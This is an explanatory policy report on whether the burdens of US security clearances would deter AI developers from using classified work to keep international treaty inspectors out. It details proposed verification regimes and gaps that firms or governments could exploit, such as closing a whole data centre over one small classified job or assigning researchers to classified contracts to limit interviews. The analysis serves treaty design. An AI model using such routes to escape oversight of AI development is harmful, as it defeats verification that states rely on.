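# Would the Costs of Classified Work Stop AI Firms from Using It to Avoid International Inspection?

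## The argument and the terms it depends on

International inspection of artificial intelligence (AI) would let governments check whether other countries keep an agreement on AI development. Private companies do most of that development, so inspectors would have to visit companies as well as state laboratories. Some of these companies also do secret work for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and no government is likely to open all of that work to foreigners. Governments would probably insist on a security exclusion, a treaty provision that lets a state keep inspectors out of a site or activity on national security grounds.

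A company that dislikes inspection might then take on classified government work to avoid it. Gaming means seeking or keeping a security exclusion mainly to avoid inspection, rather than because the work needs secrecy. The deterrence argument is that few companies would do this, because classified work brings heavy restrictions on hiring, publishing, selling and running a building. American rules matter most to this argument because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other leading developers are based in the United States.

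### What inspectors would look at

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards AI much smarter than humans as an extinction risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty built around a coalition led by the United States and China.

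Their inspectors would start with data centres. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each government would hand over a register of these clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. Inspectors would then monitor the chips continuously, whether in person, through tamper-proof cameras, by metering power and network traffic, or by rerunning a declared computing job to see whether it matches the declaration. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

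Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s perform roughly 10²² operations in a week. Before starting a monitored run, a government would have to report all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would then approve the run in writing or refuse it. They could not take data or storage devices away.

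Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, track where those researchers work, and place auditors inside selected high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected violations, which are short-notice visits to sites that a government may not have declared. The host country would have 24 hours to grant access, and no country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year.

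Inspectors would lose a lot if a site closed to them, at least in the early years of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed the technical means of checking on AI from a distance and found that most of them need years of research first. Physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, because inspectors can already count chips and install cameras. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They described six largely independent layers of verification, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence), and judged the human layers the most readily available. Secrecy law affects whistleblowers and interviews, because an employee who tells a foreign inspector about classified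 work may be committing a crime. Testing the AI models themselves would not solve the problem either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that outside evaluators need access to a model, so their method fails when development is entirely secret.

Some of the difficulty comes from the inspectors being foreign. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a scheme in which auditors and perhaps national regulators check the largest data centres. A government can let its own inspector into a secret room, but it will be far more reluctant to admit one from a rival state.

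Scher and colleagues anticipated this and did not write a blanket exemption. They would let the treaty's technical body vary its methods with a data centre's sensitivity, so that a sensitive one might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter rules for those who do enter. They concede that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but they still think it necessary to verify that such data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work, and their challenge inspections have no exception for classified sites. They also expect that training data under review may include classified material, which they would handle with supervised viewing and access logs.

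In practice, a powerful government might not need an exception. The draft requires consensus for challenge inspections on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. An online version of the same text, *Article X*, requires only a majority, which would end the single-country veto once the council had three or more members.

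Older treaties offer some guidance on places that inspectors may not enter. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, but had no right to go inside. Scher and colleagues think that watching a data centre from its perimeter would give inspectors some clues from its power draw, heat and network traffic, but not reasonable assurance.

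Chemical and nuclear agreements already let states limit what inspectors can see. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state may shroud sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict access to parts of the site. In its additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance and the locations and information associated with them.

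### Whether such an agreement exists

As of early December 2026, no international agreement appears to give inspectors a right to enter AI companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose design for an AI inspectorate grew out of an April 2026 workshop, treat such a treaty as hypothetical.

The United States and China have come closest to discussing international inspection of AI, though they are still not very close to doing so. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Two months later, their emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was still not operational (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The supply chain accord in that headline, which the United States signed with nine partners, covers technology theft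 and smuggling and the protection of infrastructure. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work.

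American companies have accepted a form of outside scrutiny at home. Signatories of a White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Hiring an auditor is very different from accepting an inspector whom a foreign government helps to choose. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports the signing of an agreement on a global AI organization. Such a body could in principle have inspectors, but its creation is not evidence that it does.

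So the security exclusion in question is a clause that negotiators have yet to write. That makes the wording worth arguing about now.

### The worry and the reply

Suppose a developer trains its commercial models in one large data centre, then wins a contract to adapt a model for the defence department and does some of that work in the same building. When inspectors ask to visit, the government tells them that the building is closed on security grounds. The inspectors lose access to the chips and the training records, and probably to frank interviews with staff. The developer is gaming the inspections if it wanted the contract in order to keep inspectors out, but if the contract was worth having anyway, the lost access is an unlucky side effect.

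No published source appears to set out the reply in full, so the version below is a reconstruction from its parts.

1. Classified status is costly. It restricts whom a firm employs, what it publishes and sells, and how it runs its buildings.
2. These costs fall on the firm.
3. The costs exceed what escaping inspection is worth to the firm.
4. So gaming will be rare.

It is hard to dispute that classified work carries costs. The closest published support is a remark in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that no regulatory workaround or premium service can substitute for clearance in classified AI work. This means a firm that wants the work can't avoid the burden, but it doesn't show how large the burden is or how much of the firm bears it. A firm may be able to confine classified work to a small unit with its own staff, rooms and computers. Whether the costs outweigh the benefit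 also depends on how much a particular firm has to fear from inspection.

Even someone who accepts all three premises should be careful with the conclusion. Whether a firm is gaming the rules depends on its motive, but inspectors care about access. A firm that takes defence work for honest reasons may close the same data centre to them, and the argument gives no reason to think this would be rare. Counting firms is also a poor measure when so few of them matter. If one of five leading developers closed its main training site to inspectors, gaming would still be uncommon, but the inspectors might have lost access to the site they most needed to see.

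The argument also assumes that the decision is the firm's. But a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to request classified status for the firm, and the government has to invoke the exclusion. The government may be glad to help if it wants to keep foreign inspectors away from its best developer, in which case the costs would deter only the firm.

### Four things that "classified status" can mean

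Much of the argument's appeal comes from its loose use of "classified status". The term can refer to a company, a site, a body of information or a right under a treaty, and the costs and benefits do not all apply to the same one.

A company is cleared when it has a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company, as a legal entity, may have access to classified information. Despite its name, a facility clearance does not classify the building or anything in it. The rules are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), a federal regulation that binds companies handling US classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the defence department, clears and reviews most of these companies. Individual employees need a personnel clearance, which is the equivalent finding about a person. Even then, they may see only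 the classified information they need for their jobs.

A cleared company needs further government approval before its site can hold classified material. The government must approve the arrangements for protecting any secret documents the company keeps or secret computing jobs it runs there. Many cleared companies never ask for this approval.

Classified information is information that the US government has formally determined must be protected from disclosure. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 defines three levels by the harm a leak could reasonably cause to national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A company can't simply label its own commercial research Secret, because the order covers only information that is owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control.

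Nuclear weapons data is the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act it is "born secret", meaning that it counts as restricted from the moment it exists, and Scher and colleagues note that a private company can create it, even by accident. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. If Congress followed that precedent, AI companies could end up with classified information they had never sought. The deterrence argument would mostly not apply to them, because it is about firms that choose to hold classified information.

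An exclusion under a treaty exists only if the treaty provides for it, and a state invokes it, not a company. American clearance rules don't determine what a foreign inspector may see. The states that negotiate the treaty decide what triggers the exclusion and how much of a firm's activity it closes to inspection.

A company can hold a facility clearance without keeping anything classified on its own premises. An imaginary software company, for example, has 800 employees, 20 of whom hold personnel clearances. Those 20 work at an air force base, where they maintain a planning system on the air force's computers. They read classified information there but take none of it away. The company has a facility clearance, but its own offices contain no classified documents and no room or computer approved for them. This kind of company is called an access-elsewhere facility. Inspectors could walk through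 its entire headquarters, and the data centre where it trains its commercial models, without coming across any classified material.

If the treaty excludes the sites of cleared contractors, this company can close its headquarters and data centre to inspectors because of 20 people who work elsewhere. It can't do so if the treaty excludes only rooms that hold classified information.

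## Who can grant classified status, and on what conditions

A company cannot grant itself a facility clearance or apply for one. Section 117.9 of the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) states, "A contractor or prospective contractor cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination." An "entity eligibility determination" is the regulation's term for a facility clearance. So a developer that wanted classified status only to keep inspectors away would need someone else's help and the government's agreement.

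### From sponsorship to decision

A company seeking clearance first needs a sponsor, which can be a government agency that awards contracts or a company that already holds a clearance. The sponsor can act at any stage where the applicant needs classified information to take part, including bidding. An AI developer therefore doesn't need an agency as its sponsor, because a defence contractor that wanted its model for a classified project could sponsor the developer as a subcontractor.

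Sponsors can be hard to find. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) concluded that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or don't understand how. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, gathered evidence from 105 organizations, most of them defence contractors. Six interviewees described contracting officials who were too busy, had no training in sponsorship, or preferred to leave it to large contractors. Large contractors, in turn, have a reason to avoid companies without clearances, since a subcontractor that already has one can start sooner. Smaller companies told MITRE that when a large contractor did sponsor them, they accepted a lower profit margin and risked exposing proprietary information. This evidence comes from companies that would like clearances to be easier to get, and it doesn't show how often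 agencies refuse.

The sponsor has to show that the company needs classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. The usual evidence is a form called the DD-254, in which the agency sets out what classified information a contract involves and how the contractor must protect it. MITRE's interviewees complained that agencies rarely provide the form before they award the contract, which makes it hard for a newcomer to prove its need in time to bid. A contract that requires only background checks doesn't qualify. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide on a recruitment site for people with clearances, lists the lack of any obvious need for classified access among DCSA's five main reasons for rejecting sponsorship requests.

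Jones reports that once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its governance documents and forms, and 45 days to request background investigations of its senior managers and send their fingerprints. The paperwork includes a chart that traces the company's ownership up to whoever ultimately controls it, a list of the people who run it, and a form (the SF 328) on its foreign owners, lenders, customers and other foreign ties.

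Three officials must hold personnel clearances: the senior manager in overall charge, a security officer, and an official responsible for spotting employees who might leak or steal information. Jones notes that one person may fill more than one of these posts. DCSA decides which other directors and executives need clearances, and it may let the company formally exclude the rest from classified information. An investor with enough influence over the company's decisions can count as one of its key managers, even without a job there.

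Most of the remaining conditions concern the company. It must exist under American law, operate in the United States or its territories, have a record of honest business dealings and employ enough cleared people to run its security programme. It must also be free of disqualifying foreign influence and pose no unacceptable risk to national security. The government decides whether a company meets these last two conditions.

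DCSA can grant an interim clearance at its discretion while the investigations continue. It can also let an agency request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract, if the agency explains its compelling need and accepts the risk in writing. According to Jones, the government charges no fee for any of this, so the company's expense is complying with the manual.

A facility clearance has no expiry date, but DCSA may end it once the company no longer needs classified information. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. DCSA may also revoke the clearance of a company that cannot or will not protect classified information. To keep its clearance, a firm using classified work to avoid inspections would therefore need a continuing supply of that work. It might not need much, because section 117.9 sets no minimum, and one small contract that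 runs for years could be enough.

### DCSA's caseload

DCSA was rejecting most of the packages it received when it tightened its submission procedures in 2023. *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) gives a rejection rate of 53% for sponsorship packages and 70% for packages seeking a new or upgraded clearance. On average, sponsorship packages went through 1.93 rounds of submission and clearance packages went through 2.5. DCSA wanted to reduce the rejection rate to about 15%.

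Jones, citing a DCSA newsletter of December 2025, reports that DCSA was handling 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returning 67% of them as incomplete. This does not show an improvement on the earlier 70%, because the newsletter combines types of package that the 2023 figures kept apart, and because DCSA may return a package without rejecting it.

These rates mostly reflect bad paperwork, which a company can correct before trying again. The newsletter attributes them to ownership charts, answers about foreign ties, and lists of managers that contradict the company's own documents. If a clearance package comes back with the same faults, DCSA removes it from the queue, but the sponsorship stays in place and the company can submit a new package. A repeated fault in a sponsorship package causes a longer delay, because the sponsor has to start over. MITRE found that first-time applicants and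 small companies have most of the trouble, while larger firms file these packages routinely. A leading AI developer would be new to the process, but it could afford experienced lawyers.

Jones also cites DCSA's budget documents, which show that the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending. It revoked no clearances and invalidated 24. Invalidation is a lesser penalty that stops a company from taking on new classified contracts, though it may continue existing ones if the agency concerned agrees. On this evidence, a company that gets a clearance is unlikely to lose it for bad behaviour.

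DCSA doesn't publish an average processing time and, in public guidance quoted by Jones, says there are too many variables to provide a timeline. The best available indication is for companies with foreign ties only, whose ownership reviews commonly take 40 weeks or more, according to MITRE. That would be a long wait for a developer that expected inspectors next month, but a developer could start the process earlier if governments spent several years negotiating a treaty.

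The process may also get faster. DCSA is planning a new computer system that it expects to allow "rapid, risk-tiered" clearances, but Jones, citing Congress's audit office, says the part that handles facility clearances is not due until fiscal 2028.

That audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also looked at what happens after companies get their clearances. Its *Industrial Security* (2026) counted more than 4,600 DCSA security reviews in fiscal 2025, along with over 800 documented security violations. Jones cites another GAO finding that matters more for a treaty, which is that roughly 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40% of the total, hold no classified material on site. These are access-elsewhere facilities, like the imaginary software company's headquarters. If a treaty closed every cleared facility to inspectors, about two in five of the closed sites would contain no classified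 material.

### What happens to foreign investors

A company's shareholders can also keep it from getting a clearance. The government considers a company to be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign party has enough power over its management or operations to expose classified information or disrupt classified work. The definition sets no fixed percentage of shares, and a foreign party can also have this power through a contract, a loan or influence over who joins the board. Officials weigh several factors together, including whether a foreign government owns part of the company, how sensitive the information is, and whether the investor's country has a record of spying on the United States.

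A company under FOCI can't get a clearance until it has reduced the risk to DCSA's satisfaction. The remedies range from a declaration by the directors to removing almost all of an owner's control.

Suppose a foreign investment fund buys 4% of an American AI developer's shares and gets no seat on the board. A board resolution may be enough. The directors identify the fund and its shares, certify that the fund will have no access to classified information, and confirm every year that the arrangement still works. The fund gives up almost nothing, since it already had no right to see classified information.

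If the fund buys a larger stake that entitles it to a board seat, but Americans still control the company, DCSA may ask for a security control agreement. At least one cleared American with no previous ties to the company or the fund must then join the board as an outside director. The fund keeps its seat, and the company can still work with classified information at any level.

A special security agreement is for a company that a foreign investor effectively owns or controls. The investor can put people on the board and have a direct say in the business, but it cannot appoint a majority of the directors, even if it owns most of the shares. The company might lose some work, because the government must usually find that its access is consistent with national security interests before it can see Top Secret information or certain other highly protected material.

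Under a proxy agreement, cleared American citizens whom the government has approved vote the fund's shares, join the board and make management decisions independently. The fund still owns the shares, and the agreement may require its consent to a few major steps, such as a merger, the sale of most of the company's assets or a bankruptcy filing. A voting trust goes further and transfers legal title to the shares to American trustees, so the fund is only a beneficiary. These two arrangements take the most control from the investor, but neither limits the company's access to classified information, so the company can compete for any classified contract.

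Foreign lenders and customers can also influence a company without owning shares in it. A developer might borrow from a foreign bank to build a data centre, or earn much of its revenue from a foreign government. DCSA could ask it to renegotiate the loan, find other customers, or separate the part of the company that does classified work from the rest. Separation might hardly change the foreign lender's relationship with the commercial business.

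No foreign owner controls OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these companies would probably need one of the lighter remedies, if they needed one at all. For them, the ownership rules mainly mean delay and paperwork. The owners of a foreign-controlled developer would have to give up their majority on the board, and perhaps their votes, to get a status they wanted mainly to avoid inspection, and many would surely rather accept inspection.

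Delay could still matter to AI developers, because they raise money so often. MITRE reports that companies need months to complete and maintain the form on foreign ties, and that final approval of agreements with DCSA can take many months or even years. A cleared company must report changes of ownership, changes of key managers and material changes in its foreign ties. Six of MITRE's interviewees said that once a company submits a change, DCSA's system stops it from submitting another until the agency has approved the first, which can take from a few days to more than a year. A developer that brought in a foreign investor in January, replaced a director in March and raised more money in June could have to wait for approval of each change before submitting the next.

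Cleared companies have also asked for more time to report significant changes in foreign ownership or influence. At a public meeting in March 2026, an industry representative urged DCSA to relax its strict 30-day limit, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (2026), which oversees the classification system. These complaints are believable, but they come from companies that have put up with the process and kept their clearances, so they are better evidence that the ownership rules are annoying than that the rules drive companies away.

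### What the government may classify

A clearance lets a company see classified information, but it doesn't make the company's own work classified. The government has to do that under Executive Order 13526. The order appears to have still been in force in July 2026, because the eCFR text of the manual from that month cites it as one of the manual's legal authorities.

To be classified, information must have the connection to the government that the order requires and fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence activities, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. An official with the proper authority must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If there is significant doubt about whether secrecy is necessary, the official must leave the information unclassified.

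When employees of a cleared company mark documents as classified, they apply decisions that the government has already made, usually in a contract's security specification or an official guide to the subject.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to save a person or organization from embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. Basic scientific research stays unclassified unless it is clearly related to national security.

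An official who classified a developer's ordinary commercial records as a favour, only to keep inspectors from reading them, would probably violate these rules. But violations would be hard to catch, because the bans depend largely on the official's purpose, and an official could often cite a legitimate one for records about a powerful AI model. For example, the records might reveal how a model finds weaknesses in computer networks, which the government could have good reason to keep from a rival state. The order lets people with authorized access challenge a classification they think is wrong, but foreign inspectors would not have that access and might not even know which documents to ask about.

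The ban on concealing violations of law may not cover a breach of the AI agreement either. That would depend on whether the breach also violated American law, which would depend on how the United States had implemented the agreement. A government that wanted to hide a breach could argue that the breach violated no law and that the information was sensitive anyway.

A bigger difference is that the order controls what officials may do with information, while a security exclusion could close a whole site. If the treaty excluded sites that do classified work, the government could classify one small job in a data centre, leave every commercial document there unclassified, and still turn inspectors away, all without misusing the classification system.

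### Whether these rules would stop gaming

The clearance rules would stop a developer from getting classified status on its own. The developer couldn't start the process without a sponsor, invent a government need, or classify its own research. A small AI company with nothing to offer the armed forces or intelligence agencies would probably not qualify.

A developer whose work the government wants is in a different position. DCSA has to establish that the government needs the company to have access to classified information, and the company's own reasons for seeking the work are not part of the test. A developer with one of the world's best models could seek classified work mainly to avoid inspection and still satisfy the conditions as well as a patriotic competitor, provided it met a real military need under a properly sponsored contract. Developers with the most capable models have the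 most to offer the government, so they would find a clearance easiest to justify, and they are also the ones inspectors most want to visit.

The complaints in MITRE's study would also matter less in such a case. An agency that badly wants a particular model has good reason to sponsor the developer and prepare the DD-254 early. It could request a limited clearance if a full one would take too long. In exceptional circumstances, the manual even allows a limited clearance for a company that has not dealt with its foreign influence, if an agency declares the company's access essential to a contract. Other conditions apply, but the exception shows how much depends on what the government wants.

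The present US government wants more AI from private companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. It gives the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. It also calls for a plan to give them enough computing power, including advanced AI facilities that meet high security requirements.

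The memorandum also tells agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced technology, which may include vetting personnel, sharing intelligence about threats and improving data centre security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) gave this as much prominence as the push for faster adoption. Officials who are helping to protect a data centre from foreign spies are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

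This is good evidence that leading developers would have little trouble finding an agency with a real use for their products. The shortage of willing sponsors that MITRE describes is mainly a problem for companies the government has not yet noticed. But this doesn't prove that the government would sponsor a developer to help it escape a treaty. The memorandum doesn't mention facility clearances, sponsorship or international inspections, and agencies might acquire many AI models without putting classified work in a developer's own data centre.

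The White House also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, and limited any exceptions to a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

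Suppose a developer used its classified work to keep inspectors out, then quarrelled with the defence department over how the armed forces could use its model. It might lose its classified contracts and so no longer need access to classified information. DCSA could then end its facility clearance. If the treaty's exclusion depended on that clearance, the developer would have to admit inspectors on top of losing a major customer.

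## Limits on who may do the work

A facility clearance covers the company, but every employee who sees classified information also needs a personnel clearance, which the government gives only to American citizens. In rare cases, non-citizens can get a narrower form of access instead. Because AI developers recruit from all over the world, this restriction may be the one that would affect them most. How much it affects them depends on how many people the classified work involves.

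### How an employee gets a clearance

If a developer wants one of its engineers to work on a classified contract, it must first determine that she needs classified information to do the job, under section 117.10 of the manual, as the eCFR gives it. The developer then submits a request for her to have access. It can submit requests only for its own employees and consultants, so a subcontractor has to submit them for its own people.

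The engineer proves her citizenship with an original or certified document, such as a birth certificate, a passport or a naturalization certificate. She gives her fingerprints and fills in the SF 86, a questionnaire about her background. The company's security officer checks that her answers are complete, but may not share them within the company or use them for anything else.

Government investigators then look into her background, with one type of investigation for Confidential and Secret clearances and another for Top Secret. They use automated record checks where they can, and any interviews cover matters that might count against her. Some agencies may also require a polygraph test or a financial disclosure form. Finally, officials decide whether she is eligible, which is called adjudication.

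Most people who go through the clearance process pass. The director of the office that reviews proposed denials for contractors' employees said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), the committee through which contractors advise the government on industrial security. Over the previous year, his office reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons for denying or revoking a clearance and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. But the 98% covers only people who went through the process, and someone who expects trouble may never apply.

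Even with a clearance, the engineer can see only the classified information she needs for her work, and only after she signs a nondisclosure agreement. If she refuses to sign, the company must deny her access and report the refusal.

The engineer's nondisclosure agreement is with the government, so her employer can't release her from it. Even a developer that wanted to be open with inspectors couldn't authorize her to describe the classified project. She could still talk about her unclassified work, but if she was unsure where the boundary lay, she might say less than she safely could. A developer that wanted to make interviews difficult could assign its leading researchers to a classified contract for a few hours a week, provided the contract really needed them.

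The most sensitive material, including nuclear weapons data, special access programmes and certain intelligence information, requires further approval from the agency that controls it. Contractors told NISPPAC that problems with the approval process for intelligence information had gone unresolved for more than a year. A trial within the Air Force department cut processing times by 60–80% and recovered about $100 million a year in billable work that had been lost while people waited.

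Officials keep checking on employees after clearing them. They used to reinvestigate people every few years, but DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search records for new information about cleared people and alert security staff. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that DCSA has about 984,000 enrolments from industry in this system.

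*Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress by GAO's Czyz (2026), reports that alerts across the government rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new classified contract, and contractors complain that DCSA gives them no reliable timetable for resolving one. A company must also report adverse information about its cleared employees. If the government suspends someone's clearance, the company must cut off that person's access immediately.

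Much of this burden falls on the employee. A researcher with offers from several AI companies might turn down an assignment that requires a background investigation, years of monitoring, and possibly a polygraph. It is hard to know how many would, but a developer that needed only a few dozen people could probably find enough volunteers.

### Why a company can't clear people in advance

Under the manual, companies must request clearances for as few people as their contracts require, and they can't use requests to build up a "cache of cleared employees". A developer whose contract needs 30 engineers can't request clearances for 500 in case it wins a bigger contract.

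This would frustrate a developer that wanted to expand its classified business quickly. But a company that wants classified status only to avoid inspections doesn't need 500 cleared engineers. It would prefer to do the minimum, and the manual requires it to keep the number of clearances low anyway.

Companies can also shorten the wait legally. An employee who leaves a classified project but stays with the company can usually return to classified work without a new investigation, as long as she remains eligible, her last investigation is current and nothing adverse has come up. A company can request an investigation for a recruit before she starts if she has accepted a written offer and will begin work within 45 days of getting her clearance.

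The quickest way to staff classified work is to hire people who already have clearances. The government generally accepts an earlier investigation if it was thorough enough for the new job. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of the vetting system, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) takes up to two days to approve transfers of already vetted workers within the defence department. It doesn't give a separate figure for contractors. A developer that can afford to recruit from defence companies might fill its first classified team without waiting for many new clearances.

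### How long a clearance takes

An employee without a clearance can expect to wait more than six months. These are DCSA's latest averages for people in industry applying for the first time, as ClearanceJobs reports them:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

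Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. DCSA had worked through a backlog of investigations, which sent a large number of finished cases to the officials who decide them. In March those officials had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret ones.

Other official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects 82 days for the tier that includes Secret clearances and 146 days for the tier that includes Top Secret, for April to June 2026. These figures cover the whole government, not just industry, and leave out the slowest 10% of cases.

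Leaving out the slowest cases can make the average wait look much shorter. If nine applications take 100 days each and a tenth takes 600, the average for the fastest 90% is 100 days, but the average for all ten is 150. DCSA and the council have begun counting every case, so the new figures look worse than the old ones even if nobody is waiting longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), which used the older method, put most Secret clearances at 60–150 days and Top Secret investigations at 120–240, but added that many applicants wait closer to six months or a year.

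Measured by the older method, the wait for a Top Secret clearance has fallen. Czyz gives a government-wide average of 206 days for early 2025, when the goal was 114. The council projects 146 days, which is almost a third lower but still nearly double its new target of 75.

All these figures should be treated with some caution. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (December 2025), GAO checked about 300 statistics that seven agencies, including DCSA, had reported for one quarter of fiscal 2024. It found that 39% were inaccurate and another 24% were incomplete. Of the figures on processing times, 86% were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of these errors came from a calculation method that didn't follow official guidance. GAO concluded that much of the data given to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 had understated how long people waited.

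Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards, so the latest figures may be better, but they are still inconsistent. For the same quarter of 2026, the council's main report puts the average Top Secret investigation at 67 days and its supplement puts it at 60, both apparently for the fastest 90% of cases. For Secret investigations, the two reports give 49 and 40 days. An estimate that a clearance takes between several months and a year is safer than a precise average.

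DCSA hopes that AI will speed up background checks. In June, one of its officials said that AI was taking them from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official described a system that makes "little tiny decisions" and passes the results to a human. That could save a lot of time on parts of an investigation, but the average times DCSA later gave to contractors were still over six months. The agency's record with new technology is also poor. According to Czyz, the defence department expected to finish its new computer system for background investigations in 2019 and now hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

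An employee may be able to start classified work before the final decision. If DCSA has found nothing adverse about her, it can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, while the investigation continues. Someone with temporary Secret eligibility can do ordinary Secret work but can't see nuclear weapons data, communications security information or NATO information. DCSA can withdraw temporary eligibility if something adverse emerges, and the employee can't appeal.

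The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work based on a preliminary decision. This figure covers many kinds of government jobs, not just those with access to classified information, and only about half of agencies supplied data for the previous quarter. Still, it suggests that the official averages overstate how long many people wait to start work.

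As with the facility clearance, a developer seeking to escape inspection could avoid the wait by getting a small team cleared while governments are still negotiating the treaty.

### The bar on non-citizens

Non-citizens don't become eligible by waiting, and they can't get temporary eligibility. Under the manual, companies must make every effort to keep them out of jobs that may require classified access. This includes permanent residents, so a researcher who has lived in California for ten years on a green card is no more eligible than a colleague who arrived last month on a work visa.

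A non-citizen can do classified work only with a limited access authorization, a rare permission to see specified classified information. To get one, the person must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a particular government contract, and there must be no suitable American readily available who has a clearance or could get one. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must also approve.

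Some AI researchers could meet this test, since only a handful of people may understand a new training method. But a limited access authorization never covers:

- Top Secret information
- nuclear weapons data
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as material on how the government protects its messages
- information that the United States has not approved for release to the person's own country
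- classified information that another government supplied
- NATO information, except for citizens of NATO countries working on a specific NATO contract

Suppose an American developer employs two researchers, one Canadian and one Chinese, who both know how to stop a model from leaking its training data, and the army wants this expertise for a Secret logistics project. The Canadian might get a limited access authorization if American officials have approved the information for release to Canada. The Chinese researcher would need the information to be approved for release to China, which is very unlikely. Neither could see intelligence information, so an intelligence agency would probably have little classified work for either.

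Limited access authorizations therefore can't solve a developer's staffing problem. They might cover one or two essential people, but the company would have to justify each case separately, and much of the work that the armed forces and intelligence agencies want from a leading AI developer would still be closed to them.

Non-citizens can also lose access to places where they do unclassified work. The manual also applies to people who don't need classified information but could see or overhear it because reasonable physical measures can't prevent this. For example, a non-citizen technician who repairs chips beside a screen showing classified data may have to work somewhere else. The number of people a company shuts out therefore depends partly on how well it separates classified work from everything else.

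### Foreign-born staff and non-citizens

This rule bars only non-citizens, so counting everyone who was born abroad exaggerates its effect. An engineer who was born in India and has become an American citizen can apply for a clearance like any other citizen.

The number of foreign-born researchers could be much larger than the number who are not citizens. In a research group of 100 people, 60 might be foreign-born and 25 of those might have become citizens, so a bar on non-citizens would apply to 35. Figures on the origins of AI researchers often record where people were born or took their first degrees, which doesn't show whether they are citizens now. At most, the foreign-born share gives an upper limit on the share of non-citizens.

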